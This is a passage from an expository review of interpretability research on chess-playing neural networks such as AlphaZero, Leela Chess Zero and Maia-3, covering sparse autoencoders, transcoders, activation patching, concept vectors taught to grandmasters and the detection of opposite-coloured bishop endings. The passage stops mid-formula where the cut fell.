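**F** contains 36 factors, each a list of 256 numbers, and **Ω** gives the amount of each factor on each square. Because none of these numbers are negative, the factors can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret. A researcher can show one factor as a heat map on a chessboard. This assumes that the network stores information about a square in the numbers for that square, which its design encourages but doesn't guarantee.

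One factor marks the squares that the player's pieces can reach diagonally. In the first layer, it covers only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right, and the rest of the calculation takes several more layers. A factor in the third layer counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help to calculate exchanges.

McGrath and colleagues extracted 36 factors from each of the 20 layers, 720 in all, and could not explain most of those from the later layers. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number per layer, that the later layers may no longer store information at the square it relates to, or that some factors may be too complex to understand on their own.

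They also used 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to measure which pieces tend to be on the board when a single activation is high. One activation in the first layer, aligned with the square e4, tends to be high when there is an opposing light-squared bishop in the centre. Because e4 is a light square, an activation that detects a bishop there will always appear to detect a light-squared bishop, whether or not the network uses square colour. This result therefore doesn't show that the network is starting to compare the colours of bishops. In later layers, the activation in the same place tends to be high when there is an opposing pawn on e4, and finally when there is a knight on c3 that attacks e4.

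### Sparse autoencoders in a transcript model

A network probably keeps track of far more than 36 things. A sparse autoencoder allows for thousands of features but lets only a few be active at a time. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 of them on one of Karvonen's transcript models, using the activations after its sixth layer. If **x** is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes the features **f** and a reconstruction **x̂**:

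**f** = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>(**x** − **b**<sub>d</sub>) + **b**<sub>e</sub>), **x̂** = *W*<sub>d</sub>**f** + **b**<sub>d</sub>.

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the two tables of weights, *W*<sub>e</sub> and *W*<sub>d</sub>, and the constants to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖ + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most features to zero. Each active feature adds its own direction, a column of *W*<sub>d</sub>, to the reconstruction.

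One of the resulting features is active when the player to move has a knight on f3. Another is active when a rook threatens a queen, wherever the two pieces stand. The autoencoder had no labels for knights or threats, and the transcript model was trained only on written moves. Many other features were dull, such as those that detect a particular symbol in the game record.

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to compare hundreds of autoencoders without reading every feature, and chess allowed them to do this automatically. They listed yes/no properties of a position, including 768 for the 12 kinds of piece on the 64 squares and a further set related to strategy. For each property, they found the feature that matched it best, as measured by

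*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A feature's precision for a property is the share of its activations in which the property is true, and its recall is the share of cases with the property in which the feature is active. The autoencoder's coverage is the average of the best scores. A second measure is how well a position can be rebuilt from features with at least 95% precision for some property.

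Both measures share part of the problem with probes, because an autoencoder earns no credit for finding a real concept that is missing from the list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the researchers' preconceptions. They also found that coverage varied widely between strategic properties.

### Replacing the parts of Leela Chess Zero

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computed them. A transcoder imitates a step of that computation by taking the same input as one part of the network and predicting that part's output using sparse features.

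In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for every layer of BT4, one of the networks of Leela Chess Zero. BT4 is a 15-layer transformer that represents each square with 1,024 numbers. It plays at grandmaster level using only its policy head, without search. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately.

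The transcoder replaces the feed-forward part. For the input **x** on one square, it computes

**z** = TopK(*W*<sub>E</sub>**x** + **b**<sub>E</sub>), **ŷ** = *W*<sub>D</sub>**z** + **b**<sub>D</sub>.

TopK keeps the 30 largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so 30 of the 16,384 features in each layer are active on each square. The output **ŷ** should match the output of the original feed-forward part.

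For the attention part, Lin and colleagues used a second kind of replacement called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It also has 16,384 features in each layer, with 30 active per square. The activation of a Lorsa feature on square *i* is

*z*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *A*<sub>*ij*</sub>(**w**·**x**<sub>*j*</sub>),

where **w**·**x**<sub>*j*</sub> is a single number read from square *j*, and *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the weight that square *i* gives to it. The separate terms of the sum show where the information came from. For instance, a bishop-movement feature may be active on h7 because of a large term from d3, where the bishop stands.

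The replacements approximate the original output in every layer with a typical error below 30% of its size, and they account for at least 60% of its variation. The attention replacements in the middle layers are the least accurate. The features could therefore miss a concept in the calculation.

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to one recognisable thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for individual units of the original feed-forward parts. The players didn't see which squares the Lorsa features drew on, which may have lowered those features' scores.

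### Checking features against written rules

Lin and colleagues then tested their interpretations by writing a rule for each of 21 features and comparing it with up to 1,000 of the feature's activations. They counted a feature as active on a square if its activation there exceeded 10% of its highest value. The table shows seven of the 21 features.

| Squares where the feature should be active | Precision | Recall |
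|---|---|---|
| Squares with an opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Pieces that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| All squares, if the position's value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Squares where the player can exchange queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Squares where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares of the same colour as the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |

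The simplest features match their rules almost perfectly, while the tactical ones match less well. Lin and colleagues think some of the low precision comes from weak activations that the test counts as errors. They attribute low recall mainly to feature splitting, in which several narrow features each cover part of a category that a person would describe with one rule.

These figures are for features that the researchers could already interpret. The 21 are a tiny and favourable selection from the replacements' 491,520 features (15 layers × 2 parts × 16,384). One is for positions with a very high value and another for positions with a very low value, but none is for positions that are probably drawn.

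A rule can fit a feature that has no effect on play, so Lin and colleagues also changed some of the features to test their effect. In their main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, because a bishop on d3 protects it there. BT4's policy head gives this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7. Three Lorsa features carry information about the bishop from the d3 square to the h7 square. Cutting this connection in all three lowered the probability of the checkmate to 23.4%.

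Subtracting twice the normal contribution of these features lowered it to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that similar features in other layers had compensated for the first, milder change. But subtracting that much does more than remove the features' information, and may produce activations that BT4 would never compute in a real position.

Switching off the feature for the player's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%. Switching off the feature was meant to imitate removing the pawn, so the similar results are good evidence that the feature represents the pawn in this position.

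### Squares of the king's colour

The last feature in the table, from the attention part of a middle layer, matters most for bishop endings. A feature unrelated to square colour would match the colour of the king's square about half the time, but this one matched in every activation tested. The standard input to networks of this type doesn't mark squares as light or dark, so BT4 has apparently learned to distinguish them, at least relative to the king.

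That would be enough to recognise opposite-coloured bishops. As before, let β be +1 for a piece on a light square and −1 for a piece on a dark one, and let β<sub>k</sub> be the value for the king. Since β<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> = 1,

β<sub>w</sub>β<sub>b</sub> = (β<sub>w</sub>β<sub>k</sub>)(β<sub>b</sub>β<sub>k</sub>).

The network can therefore compare each bishop with the king instead of comparing the bishops directly. Suppose White, to move, has a king on e3 and a bishop on d3, and Black has a bishop on d6. The king stands on a dark square, so the feature should be active on d6, which is also dark, and inactive on d3, which is light. If it is active under exactly one of the two bishops, they are on opposite colours. This works wherever the king stands, because moving it to a square of the other colour flips the feature under both bishops.

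The recall of 8.6% is a serious obstacle to this idea. Every position has 32 squares of the king's colour, so the feature could be active on all of them in about one position in twelve, or on two or three in every position. Lin and colleagues show an example where it is active on all 32, which suggests the first, but they don't report what distinguishes these positions. The feature might respond to bishops that can attack the king, or to something unrelated to bishops. Other features may cover the remaining positions, but nobody has identified them.

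Lin and colleagues have shown that one part of the concept exists in BT4. They don't report changing this feature to see what happens, so it is unclear whether the network uses it to compare bishops.

### Features in a model of human players

Choosing features by hand makes it hard to know how typical they are. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, came closer to a random sample. They designed a type of transformer that processes each square separately and used it for Maia-3, a network that predicts which moves people of a given rating will play. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on the feed-forward parts of its fourth and fifth layers. The features of each layer *i* help to predict the output of that layer and of the later one:

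**a**<sub>*i*</sub> = ReLU(*W*<sub>*i*</sub>**x**<sub>*i*</sub> + **b**<sub>*i*</sub> − **τ**<sub>*i*</sub>), **ŷ**<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*≤*j*</sub> (*V*<sub>*ij*</sub>**a**<sub>*i*</sub> + **c**<sub>*ij*</sub>).

The thresholds **τ**<sub>*i*</sub> are learned, and they set weak activations to zero.

The transcoder has 8,192 features, in arbitrary order. Monroe and colleagues examined the first 20 in each layer and gave descriptions for 38. They marked six of these as not interpretable and a seventh, which covers various key squares in endings, as not fully interpretable. One feature detects an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop, and another detects the square from which a piece can blockade an enemy pawn. Some features made sense only after the researchers looked at the exact square where each was active.

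This is a fairer sample than a list of successes, although the researchers chose these two layers because they seemed the easiest to interpret. The descriptions are also less reliable than Lin and colleagues' rules, because they come from looking at the positions with the highest activations, without measuring precision or recall. Maia-3 learned from human games, so its features may reflect what human players know, whereas AlphaZero's can't, at least directly.

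### Concepts from AlphaZero's choice of plan

The features discussed so far describe single positions, but some chess knowledge concerns plans. This knowledge may show up when a network rates one line of play above another. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, used this idea to look for features of Leela Chess Zero associated with good or inferior lines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used it to look for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not know.

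They began with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which the final version and one rated 75 points lower preferred different moves. For each position, they took the line that AlphaZero's search preferred and several lines that it considered clearly worse. They then looked for a list of weights **v** whose product with the activations is at least as high along the preferred line as along the others:

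minimise Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*v*<sub>*i*</sub>| subject to **v**·**z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ **v**·**z**<sub>*t*,*j*</sub><sup>−</sup> for every step *t* and every worse line *j*.

Here **z**<sup>+</sup> and **z**<sup>−</sup> are the activations along the preferred and the worse lines. The list **v** is called a concept vector. Minimising the sum of its absolute values sets most of the weights to zero. The optimisation problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. As written, the formula has the useless solution **v** = 0, so a working version also needs a minimum gap between the two sides or another way to fix the scale. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

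Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts with known labels. They measured how often the inequalities held for new examples in the last layer before the policy and value heads separate. The rate was 99% for the presence of a type of piece, 92% for themes from a collection of strategic puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's handwritten scores, compared with about 50% for guessing. Adding a puzzle theme's vector to the activations also helped the policy head solve more puzzles on that theme.

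A vector derived from one position may describe only that position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a student network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on the final version's move probabilities in some of these positions, then chose moves in others. As a control, the researchers trained students on randomly chosen positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

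The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. For each set, they found the main directions in which the activations vary and measured how accurately the first *k* directions could reconstruct the concept vector. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave a smaller error than those from human games for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

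The novelty test compares kinds of positions rather than knowledge. Grandmasters may understand an idea that rarely comes up in their games, perhaps because both players see it coming and avoid it, and the test would still count it as new.

### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four leading grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player received three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. The players had two hours to solve these puzzles, one hour to study them with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's notes didn't give a wrong reason for it.

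The study reports percentages without linking them to names. The puzzle counts below are calculated from those percentages and the size of each set.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +6 |

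Together the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 52 (46%) after it. If all the puzzles were equally hard and independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only a few per cent of the time. Neither condition is certain to hold. The second set contained different puzzles, and Schut and colleagues accept that difficulty may have varied. The fourth player solved just one more puzzle after the lesson than before it.

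The trial also had no control group. The student networks had been compared with others trained on random positions, but no grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison. The players may have learned something more general than the individual concepts, for example that AlphaZero often prefers a quiet move to an obvious attack. That would raise their scores, since an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Kramnik had also co-written an earlier paper on AlphaZero with McGrath and colleagues. No later test checked whether the improvement lasted.

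The players' comments give a better idea of what they learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero puts a bishop on g5 to provoke Black's pawn to h6, then retreats it to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3. In one line that follows, White gives up the queen for two minor pieces, which works only because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. On another concept, giving up material for space, a player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one.

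In one puzzle, AlphaZero evaluated a queen ending as level, then pushed a pawn and forced the draw at once. A grandmaster agreed that the position was a draw, but objected that other moves also kept the draw and gave a human opponent a chance to make a mistake. AlphaZero trains against itself to predict results, so its training doesn't favour a difficult draw over an easy one.

### The search for opposite-coloured bishops

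No published feature seems to correspond to opposite-coloured bishops. The concept is not among the 21 features that Lin and colleagues checked, the 38 that Monroe and colleagues describe, or the factors that McGrath and colleagues explain. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) compares two networks' evaluations of 20 positions with opposite-coloured bishops, but doesn't look for a feature inside the networks.

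The failure to find a feature for the drawishness of opposite-coloured bishop endings is weak evidence that none exists, because researchers have described only a tiny fraction of the features extracted from BT4. Schut and colleagues' method was unlikely to find the concept because its novelty filter favours ideas missing from human games, and players have known about these endings for centuries. Schut and colleagues also removed puzzles with known theoretical solutions, such as those in tablebases.

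One Maia-3 feature involves the colours of two bishops. It is active on an enemy knight that the player's bishop attacks and the enemy's bishop defends. Both bishops can reach the knight's square, so they must be on squares of the same colour. If this description is accurate, the feature can't be active in an opposite-coloured bishop ending. But most same-coloured bishop endings have no knights, so the feature is inactive in those too and doesn't distinguish the two kinds of ending.

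A direct search would be fairly easy, since a program can check whether the bishops in any position are on opposite colours. Researchers could take positions with exactly one bishop on each side, half of them on opposite colours, and compare every feature with the definition. They would need to look at precision and recall separately, because a useless feature and a useful one can have the same *F*<sub>1</sub>. A useless feature that is always active has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an *F*<sub>1</sub> of 0.67. If the network has one feature for a light-squared bishop against a dark-squared one and another for the reverse, each could have a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. Each would also have an *F*<sub>1</sub> of 0.67, although together they would recognise the concept perfectly.

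A match would establish only that the network recognises these positions, not that it expects more draws in them.

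## Whether a network uses the concepts it contains

A probe or a sparse feature can show that a network contains information about a concept, such as the colours of two bishops. Researchers need other evidence to show that the network's output depends on this information, or that the concept still works in positions unlike the training data.

| Claim | Test | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
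| The information is present | Train a probe and compare it with one on an untrained network | The probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept |
| The output depends on it | Change the information inside the network and see whether the output changes | The change may disturb other information too |
| The output depends on it | Build positions where only a program that uses the concept should find the right move | Search or a simpler rule may find the same move |
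| It works in unfamiliar positions | Repeat the tests on positions unlike the training data | The new positions may be harder for other reasons |

Karvonen tested whether a transcript model uses its internal board by deleting pieces from that board, and Lin and colleagues tested whether BT4 uses certain features by changing them. Both methods add chosen numbers to the network's activations or subtract them, which can produce activations that the network would never compute by itself. Activation patching reduces this risk by copying in activations from another position.

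### Activation patching

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether a network uses information about later moves to choose the next one. They studied a 15-layer transformer from Leela Chess Zero that keeps a separate list of numbers for each square. They used only its policy head, without search, which is still strong enough for a Lichess rating above 2600.

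In one of their puzzles, White wins by putting a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Patching can test whether the network's choice of the knight move depends on the rook move that follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the knight move.
2. Change what stands on h6, so that the network prefers another move. Run the network on this altered board and save its activations.
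3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but in one middle layer replace the activations on h4 with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish as usual, and see how far the probability of the knight move has fallen.

The two boards differ only on h6, so the saved numbers for h4 can differ from the original ones only because the network computed something about h4 from the rest of the board. If the network had chosen the knight move without using information about the rook, replacing the original numbers with the saved ones should make little difference.

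In this puzzle, patching has its largest effect on h6 in the early layers, on h4 in the middle layers and on g6 in the late layers. This is consistent with the network first processing the board, then computing how the position affects the rook move, and finally selecting the knight move.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues repeated this on about 22,500 puzzles. They measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the correct move,

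log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. That is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than this one, the changed square and the first move's landing square. It averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

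They also found a route the information takes. An attention head is a part of a layer that sets how much information each square takes from every other square. In one of the network's 360 heads, a single weight controls how much the first move's landing square takes from the second move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

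Other heads each follow the moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues blocked the information carried away from the second move's landing square by the heads for the piece that makes that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe could also predict the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

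The patching results are much stronger evidence than the probe alone, but they come from unusual positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only those that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They also chose changes to the board that affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square where the first move landed, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. So the results show that Leela's network uses look-ahead in some tactical positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary play.

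*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the player's third and fourth moves. The third move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. For the fourth move, which is the seventh in the line counting both sides' moves, a probe's accuracy was low but better than on an untrained network. The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues singled out mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, especially if checkmate followed. In the shortest puzzles, no single head mattered much when the opponent moved elsewhere.

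Cruz also tested 609 positions in which the network gave each of two good moves a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of a later move in the line that began with one of them often raised the probability of the other. This suggests that the network can compare two lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

Critics of the look-ahead interpretation argue that the network may have learned patterns several moves long instead of a general method of calculation. A strong player may recognise the knight sacrifice and rook checkmate at a glance, having seen many similar ones. Patching h4 would disrupt recognition of a pattern that includes h4, just as it would disrupt calculation. A general method should work even in strange positions that don't match any pattern the network has learned. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't settle which of the two the network uses.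 But on either account the network's move depends on information about a later move, and patching tests for that dependence.

This kind of look-ahead could help a network detect that a series of trades leads to an opposite-coloured bishop ending. It is far too short to show that the ending is a draw, because the tests found only faint signs of look-ahead at seven moves and a blockade can last until the fifty-move rule applies. A network that predicts the draw without search must base that prediction on the position itself.

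### Right answers that the last layer overrides

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked at puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They applied the policy head to the activations after each layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get move probabilities for every layer. They call a puzzle forgotten if a middle layer ranks the correct move first but the final output does not. With selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

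The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching produced the same pattern as before, though the effects were somewhat smaller, and a probe predicted the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate-in-two puzzle, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8%. Setting the single weight from the earlier experiment to zero lowered this to 1.0%. The look-ahead therefore still affected the output, but other influences outweighed it.

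Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned bias towards safe moves, because 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice and the network usually preferred a quiet move. To measure the bias, they took scores such as king safety from Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation. For a score *c*, they calculated the change expected from a layer's move probabilities:

Δ*c* = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> π(*m*) (*c*(*s*<sub>*m*</sub>) − *c*(*s*)).

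Here *s* is the position, *s*<sub>*m*</sub> is the position after move *m*, and π(*m*) is the probability the layer gives to *m*. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations just before the last layer so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

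This is good evidence that a bias towards safety contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that the shift merely uncovers answers the network had already found. With the shift, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so any change that makes the network favour riskier moves should help with some of them. The last layer is also useful in ordinary games. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer 1670.

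The training method would not have taught the network these errors directly. Leela's policy head, like AlphaZero's, is trained on the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The network had probably never trained on these positions, and a bias that is sensible in most games caused its errors.

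The network's policy and value heads can also disagree. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move better than the position after the policy head's move. Researchers who tested for drawishness only by looking at a network's preferred moves could therefore miss an expectation of a draw that is clear from its evaluations.

### Behavioural tests in Hex

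Researchers can also test whether a program relies on a concept without examining its internals, by building positions in which it has to use the concept to choose the right move. Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) for an AlphaZero-type program that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. One player always succeeds, so there are no draws.

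The simplest of Lovering and colleagues' nine concepts is the bridge, two separate pieces that share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. To test the program, they placed a bridge on the board and joined it to the player's edges. They arranged the opponent's pieces so that the opponent would win if the player failed to complete the bridge. The opponent then filled one of the two cells, and the program passed the test if it filled the other.

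Researchers built 100 test boards for each of seven useful patterns, and by the end of training the program could use all seven to win. The other two concepts describe cells that aren't worth filling because they can't affect the result. In tests of these concepts, the program still made a useless move 25% of the time.

Lovering and colleagues trained the probes on separate boards with and without each pattern. From each probe's accuracy, they subtracted that of a control probe trained on the same boards with the cells rearranged in a fixed way, which keeps all the information about the pieces but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. The probes did well on most of the useful patterns and worse on the useless cells, which broadly agrees with the behavioural tests.

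The two methods gave different results for some patterns near the edges of the board. Probes detected these patterns easily, but the control probes did nearly as well, so the corrected scores were low. The program still learned to use the patterns. A concept can therefore have a low corrected score because it is easy to detect in other ways, even when the program contains it.

The program's play also began to improve before the probes did. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search discovered the patterns first and the network then learned them from it. A program with search may therefore pass a behavioural test by calculating the winning reply, even if its network doesn't yet represent the concept. A simpler rule could also pass all seven tests of useful patterns, since the right move in each one stops the opponent from completing a winning chain. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge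 this. They didn't alter the network to see whether its play depended on what the probes had found.

A failed test can also be misleading. The program is not rewarded for winning quickly, and in one won position it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. When Lovering and colleagues left out the opponent's threat to win, the program passed fewer tests because it could win more slowly. A chess test of drawishness would have the same problem, since a program need not head for an opposite-coloured bishop ending if several other moves also draw. A fair test would need positions where trading into that ending is the only way to avoid losing.

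### Shuffled starting positions

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. The rules are otherwise almost the same as in standard chess, but memorised openings are of little use. A network that has learned general principles should keep more of its strength in Chess960 than one that relies on familiar positions.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues write in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the 270-million-parameter ChessBench network drops from a rating of 2750 to near amateur level in Chess960. They give no measurement of their own, and the figures that Ruoss and colleagues published are for a 9-million-parameter network, which was rated 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960, both mainly against other programs on Lichess. On a single rating scale, that 515-point gap would give the weaker player an expected score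 of about 5%. But Lichess rates the two games separately, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much strength the network lost.

Mészáros and colleagues tested their own 270-million-parameter network in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, and against people and programs on Lichess. In the Chess960 tournament, full-strength Stockfish made the first ten moves for each side. They also tested the network on Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The opponents in the Horde tournament used another engine, Fairy-Stockfish.

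| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the tournament | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Place among six programs | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Rating relative to the tournament average | +88 | −110 | −350 |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players rated lower | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

The network's tournament rating, relative to the average of its five opponents, was roughly 240 points lower in Chess960 than in ordinary chess. On Lichess it did almost as well in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings and so play worse in Chess960 too, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. If so, the Lichess result makes the network look more adaptable than it is. Horde is a less useful test of chess concepts, because its goal differs from the one the network was trained for.

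The network did better with unfamiliar combinations of pieces in puzzles than in positions taken from games. Mészáros and colleagues collected 1,000 puzzles of kinds they had removed from training, such as positions with three queens or with two bishops on the same colour. The network found Stockfish's best move in 67.7% of them, compared with 70.5% of ordinary puzzles. In similar positions from games, its agreement with Stockfish nearly halved. A puzzle has only one good move, so disagreement with Stockfish is a clearer sign of a mistake. But the unusual piece may have nothing to do with the solution.

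### Missing concepts and concepts tied to familiar positions

A fall in playing strength doesn't show which concepts failed. Lomasov and colleagues tried to find out by probing the 270-million-parameter ChessBench network for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). They trained their probes on expert-labelled positions from ordinary chess and tested them on 240 positions from Chess960 games. The accuracy of their best type of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% for control of the centre. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks genuine understanding of the concepts.

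The results don't establish this. The network may represent an outpost in Chess960 along a slightly different direction, which a probe trained on ordinary chess would miss. Training the probes on Chess960 positions should avoid that problem, but it didn't restore their accuracy. However, there were only 40 positions for each concept, which may be too few for a probe to do well even if the network contains the information. The experts who labelled the two collections may also have chosen clearer examples in one than in the other.

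The forgotten puzzles show that a program can fail even when the relevant information is present and active. To tell whether a network lacks a concept in an unfamiliar position, researchers would need to test for it there with a probe trained on enough similar positions. If the probe detected the concept and strengthening it improved the network's play, the concept would be present but too weak to decide the move. If the probe detected nothing, the network would more likely have failed to form the concept in that position.

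The Chess960 results are even weaker evidence about endings. A shuffled start mainly changes the opening, and once most of the pieces are gone, the position may look like any other ending, so a network could play Chess960 openings badly and still judge opposite-coloured bishop endings well.

A more relevant test would use an unfamiliar ending. Suppose White had a second light-squared bishop in the blockade described at the start. It couldn't attack any of the dark squares that Black needs, so it should help little. A network that had learned why the blockade holds should still evaluate the position as close to a draw, even if it had never trained on such positions, whereas one that had learned only what these endings usually look like would probably treat the extra bishop as a large advantage. The position has seven pieces, so a tablebase could give the exact result.

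## Opposite-coloured bishops in learned evaluations

To evaluate an opposite-coloured bishop ending, a network has to compare the colours of the bishops' squares and adjust the value of an extra pawn accordingly. An evaluation that adds up separate scores for each piece on each square cannot do either.

### Comparing two square colours

Suppose each side has exactly one bishop. Let *x* be 1 if White's bishop is on a light square and 0 if it is on a dark one, and let *y* be the same for Black's bishop. The bishops are on opposite colours when exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1, a condition called exclusive-or.

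No weighted sum can detect whether the bishops are on opposite colours. As with separate piece values for each square, the scores for the two opposite-coloured cases always add up to the same total as the scores for the two same-coloured cases, so the opposite-coloured cases can't both score higher than the same-coloured ones.

One extra step is enough to solve the problem. With the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero,

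*o* = ReLU(*x* + *y*) − 2 ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1)

is 1 for opposite colours and 0 for the same colour. This is a tiny calculation for a network with millions of settings.

Finding *x* and *y* is harder for a network like AlphaZero's. Most of its layers apply the same weights at every square, so bishops on d4 and e4 look alike locally. The network can compute a square's colour from the square's distance to the edges of the board, or the last layers of the value head can compute it, since they can weight each square separately.

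AlphaZero's network might also detect opposite-coloured bishops without representing square colours. On an empty board, a bishop can reach any square of its colour in at most two moves. Two same-coloured bishops therefore either attack each other or both attack some third square, while opposite-coloured bishops never do either. The network already tracks diagonal moves, so it could use them to detect this difference, although pawns and kings blocking the diagonals would make this less reliable.

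A handwritten program can identify opposite-coloured bishops more easily than a learned evaluation can because it has the number of each square. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200123-1659* (2020) records a change to Stockfish that replaced a table lookup with arithmetic on the two square numbers. This cut the time for ten million comparisons from 39.4 to 11.4 seconds.

Training doesn't always find a calculation that a network could represent. Stockfish's developers once switched off its network in endings with a bishop and pawns against pawns because the network could not recognise draws with the wrong rook pawn, according to Next Chess Move's *Use classical eval for Bishop vs Pawns*. Recognising those draws also requires comparing two colours, the bishop's and the promotion square's.

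### Shrinking an advantage

Drawishness also can't be a bonus or penalty that the network adds to its evaluation. Let *m* be White's advantage before the program considers the colours of the bishops. Adding a term gives

*v* = *m* + *co*.

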